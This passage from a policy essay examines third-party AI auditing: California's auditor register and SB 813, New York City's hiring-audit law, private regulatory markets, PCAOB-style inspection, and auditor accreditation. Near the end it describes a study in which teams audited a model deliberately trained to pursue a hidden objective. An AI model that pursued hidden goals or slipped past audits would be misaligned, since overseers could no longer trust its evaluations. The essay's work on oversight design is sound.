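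The register has few entry requirements. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must supply contact details, a description of its services, its procedures and any certifications, but does not have to pass an examination. It must follow recognised standards where suitable ones exist, describe what it could not check, and keep its evidence for ten years. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond. The register must include a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

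At a hearing on an earlier draft, a California Chamber of Commerce representative called the register "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reports. The criticism was fair, though businesses that might have to pay for audits have a reason to oppose the register. SB 813 partly addresses the problem by requiring working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards, which gives those companies a say in what counts as a good audit.

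SB 813 could make it harder for embedded evaluators to qualify as auditors. The agency must consider, among other criteria, whether an auditor has no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. If the agency reads that phrase strictly, METR might not qualify, because its team depends on Anthropic's offices and hardware.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to create a market for AI audits. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotion. These employers must hire an independent auditor to test the tool for bias at least once a year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

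The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the group selected most often. For example, if a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the impact ratio for women is:

28% / 40% = 0.70

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.70 can keep using the tool, but it must first publish that ratio, which rejected applicants could use against it in court.

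In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from only 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices about the use of automated tools from only 13.

Some of the other employers may have been obeying the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides them. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets this test, so one that says its managers make up their own minds can conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders cannot tell that employer from one that is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

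In a related 2024 study, *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, so auditors, software vendors and employers settled those questions themselves. Bad results may also have stayed private, since some of the researchers have said that auditors told them of clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

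The city did little to find violators. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. They also reviewed 32 companies in which the department had found one case of non-compliance, and found at least 17 potential cases.

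Fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500, and each day of use can count as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could in theory owe more than $500,000, but there is almost no enforcement, so the employer could expect to pay nothing.

Illinois will probably avoid the problem of null compliance because it defines the companies it covers by their computing power and revenue, makes them file statements with the state, and publishes a list of those that do. A missing audit would be easy to notice. Audit quality would be much harder to judge than in New York City, where anyone with the hiring data can recalculate an impact ratio.

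### Should private regulators compete?

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a market with stronger controls. Anthropic is one of the companies such a market would regulate. They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public.

Under their plan, a government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors its clients and enforces compliance. Regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government checks whether each regulator's clients achieve the outcome, and withdraws the regulator's licence if they don't.

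Private regulators would have a commercial reason to develop better tests, which a government department often lacks. But like auditors whom developers choose, they would also have a reason to go easy on their clients. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to watch the results and so prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

This could work well if failures are common enough to count. Suppose a government allows self-driving cars one accident per million miles, and a private regulator's clients drive 100 million miles a year. The government would expect about 100 accidents. If there were 200, it would know that the regulator was too lenient.

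Catastrophic AI failures are so rare that a government would struggle to judge a regulator by counting them. Suppose the target is a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 per developer, and one regulator oversees five developers for ten years. If the regulator meets the target, the chance that no disaster occurs is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. If it is so lenient that the risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In either case, the government would probably see ten years without a disaster and renew the regulator's licence.

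The government could use more immediate targets, such as how often its own testers get past a developer's safeguards. But officials would then need much of the expertise that the plan assumes they lack, and private regulators would learn to focus on whatever the officials measured.

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers for three years at a time, according to the bill texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have started from the presumption that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. Certification would have been voluntary, so this protection was the incentive to buy it.

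That reward could have worsened the problem of lenient auditors, because a certificate from a lenient certifier would have given the developer the same presumption as one from a strict certifier. Scholl criticised this scheme. Legislators removed the presumption, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the source of an earlier version.

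### Who audits the auditors?

American accountants largely oversaw themselves until Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts and soon collapsed too. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

The board registers audit firms, sets standards and inspects a selection of each firm's audits. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers to see whether its evidence supported its conclusion. The board can fine a firm or ban it from the market. Compulsory fees, mainly from listed companies, pay for most of this work.

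Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) used these refusals to compare foreign auditors open to inspection with those that were not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation.

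The two groups were similar before inspections began, which makes it more likely that the inspections caused the difference. However, countries that refused access may have differed in other ways, and a warning about a client's future is only an indirect sign of a good audit. The evidence is still encouraging for AI audits, because inspection appears to have helped even though companies choose and pay their accountants, as developers choose and pay their auditors under the rules described above.

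An AI board could inspect every frontier audit if there were only ten a year. It would need to see the auditor's full evidence, including the developer's secrets. Illinois would have to change its law to allow this, since even the audit reports the state sees may be redacted. Auditors would also have to be allowed to keep notes detailed enough for an inspector to follow their work.

The board would need protection from the firms it inspected. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to examine, partly from former PCAOB employees the firm had hired. AI experts already move between developers and evaluators, and the board would recruit from the same small group.

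Punishing a bad auditor would be even harder. A regulator may hesitate to close one of four large accounting firms, and Anthropic has no ready replacement for METR. Fines, or a ban on the individuals responsible, would be more credible threats than closure.

Another rule from accounting law would be easy to copy. A listed company's auditor must be hired by its independent audit committee, not by the managers who prepared the accounts. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised that independent board committees will receive auditors' reports. They could also let those committees choose the auditor and approve its terms.

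### What should an accredited auditor be able to do?

Accreditation checks auditors before they start, whereas PCAOB inspections review work they have already done. Avani Desai runs Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic's AI management system. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the White House Accord leaves a critical gap because it does not specify who is qualified to audit or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, independent quality checks and, where appropriate, accreditation.

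She is right about the gap, and right to warn about a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then assesses them. But Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses, and a rule that favoured accredited firms would give it an advantage over METR or Apollo Research, which built their reputations on research. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants has a similar interest, because it has joined the AI Underwriting Company in offering accountants' examinations together with AIUC-1 certification.

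California's AB 1405 gives accountants an advantage by treating a licensed accounting firm as meeting the register's rules on independence and competence if it follows its own profession's standards. The accountancy board, which already regulates these firms, also investigates complaints. This avoids duplicate rules. However, an accountant's licence shows that a firm can examine records and controls, and is only weak evidence that anyone there can get past a frontier model's safeguards.

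The arrival of the PCAOB shows that stricter requirements can drive out weak auditors but also leave fewer competitors. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 reforms. The firms that left were of lower quality on average, and their former clients' new auditors were more likely to warn of financial trouble.

The AI audit market has too few auditors to lose many. In the earlier example with ten audits a year, three auditors could only just cover their fixed costs, so any additional expense would push one out. Accreditation could also shut out a small team that is excellent at one task, such as biology tests, but cannot afford a compliance department. Accrediting auditors separately for each task would reduce this problem, as would lower fees for small firms.

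Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* is more hopeful. It reports that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, and suggests that the state could become a good place for start-ups. Licensing might help a new firm by giving customers a reason to trust it before it has a record, but only if the licence tests something they care about.

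Customers would learn more about an auditor from practical tests than from a review of its procedures. Accredited laboratories often have to analyse samples whose contents the test organiser knows. An accreditor could similarly have AI auditors examine a model with a planted flaw. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described such an exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, while the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not.

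A test like this would let a small research group compete with a large consultancy on skill, though someone would have to pay for new test models as auditors became familiar with the old ones. It would show whether an auditor can find a problem, but not whether it would report one in a paying client's model, so inspections would still be necessary.

The state deadlines leave little time to set up either. Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028. California's criteria for expert auditors are due the same month, and its register becomes compulsory a year later. Developers will therefore probably choose auditors for their first mandatory audits before any state has approved an auditor.
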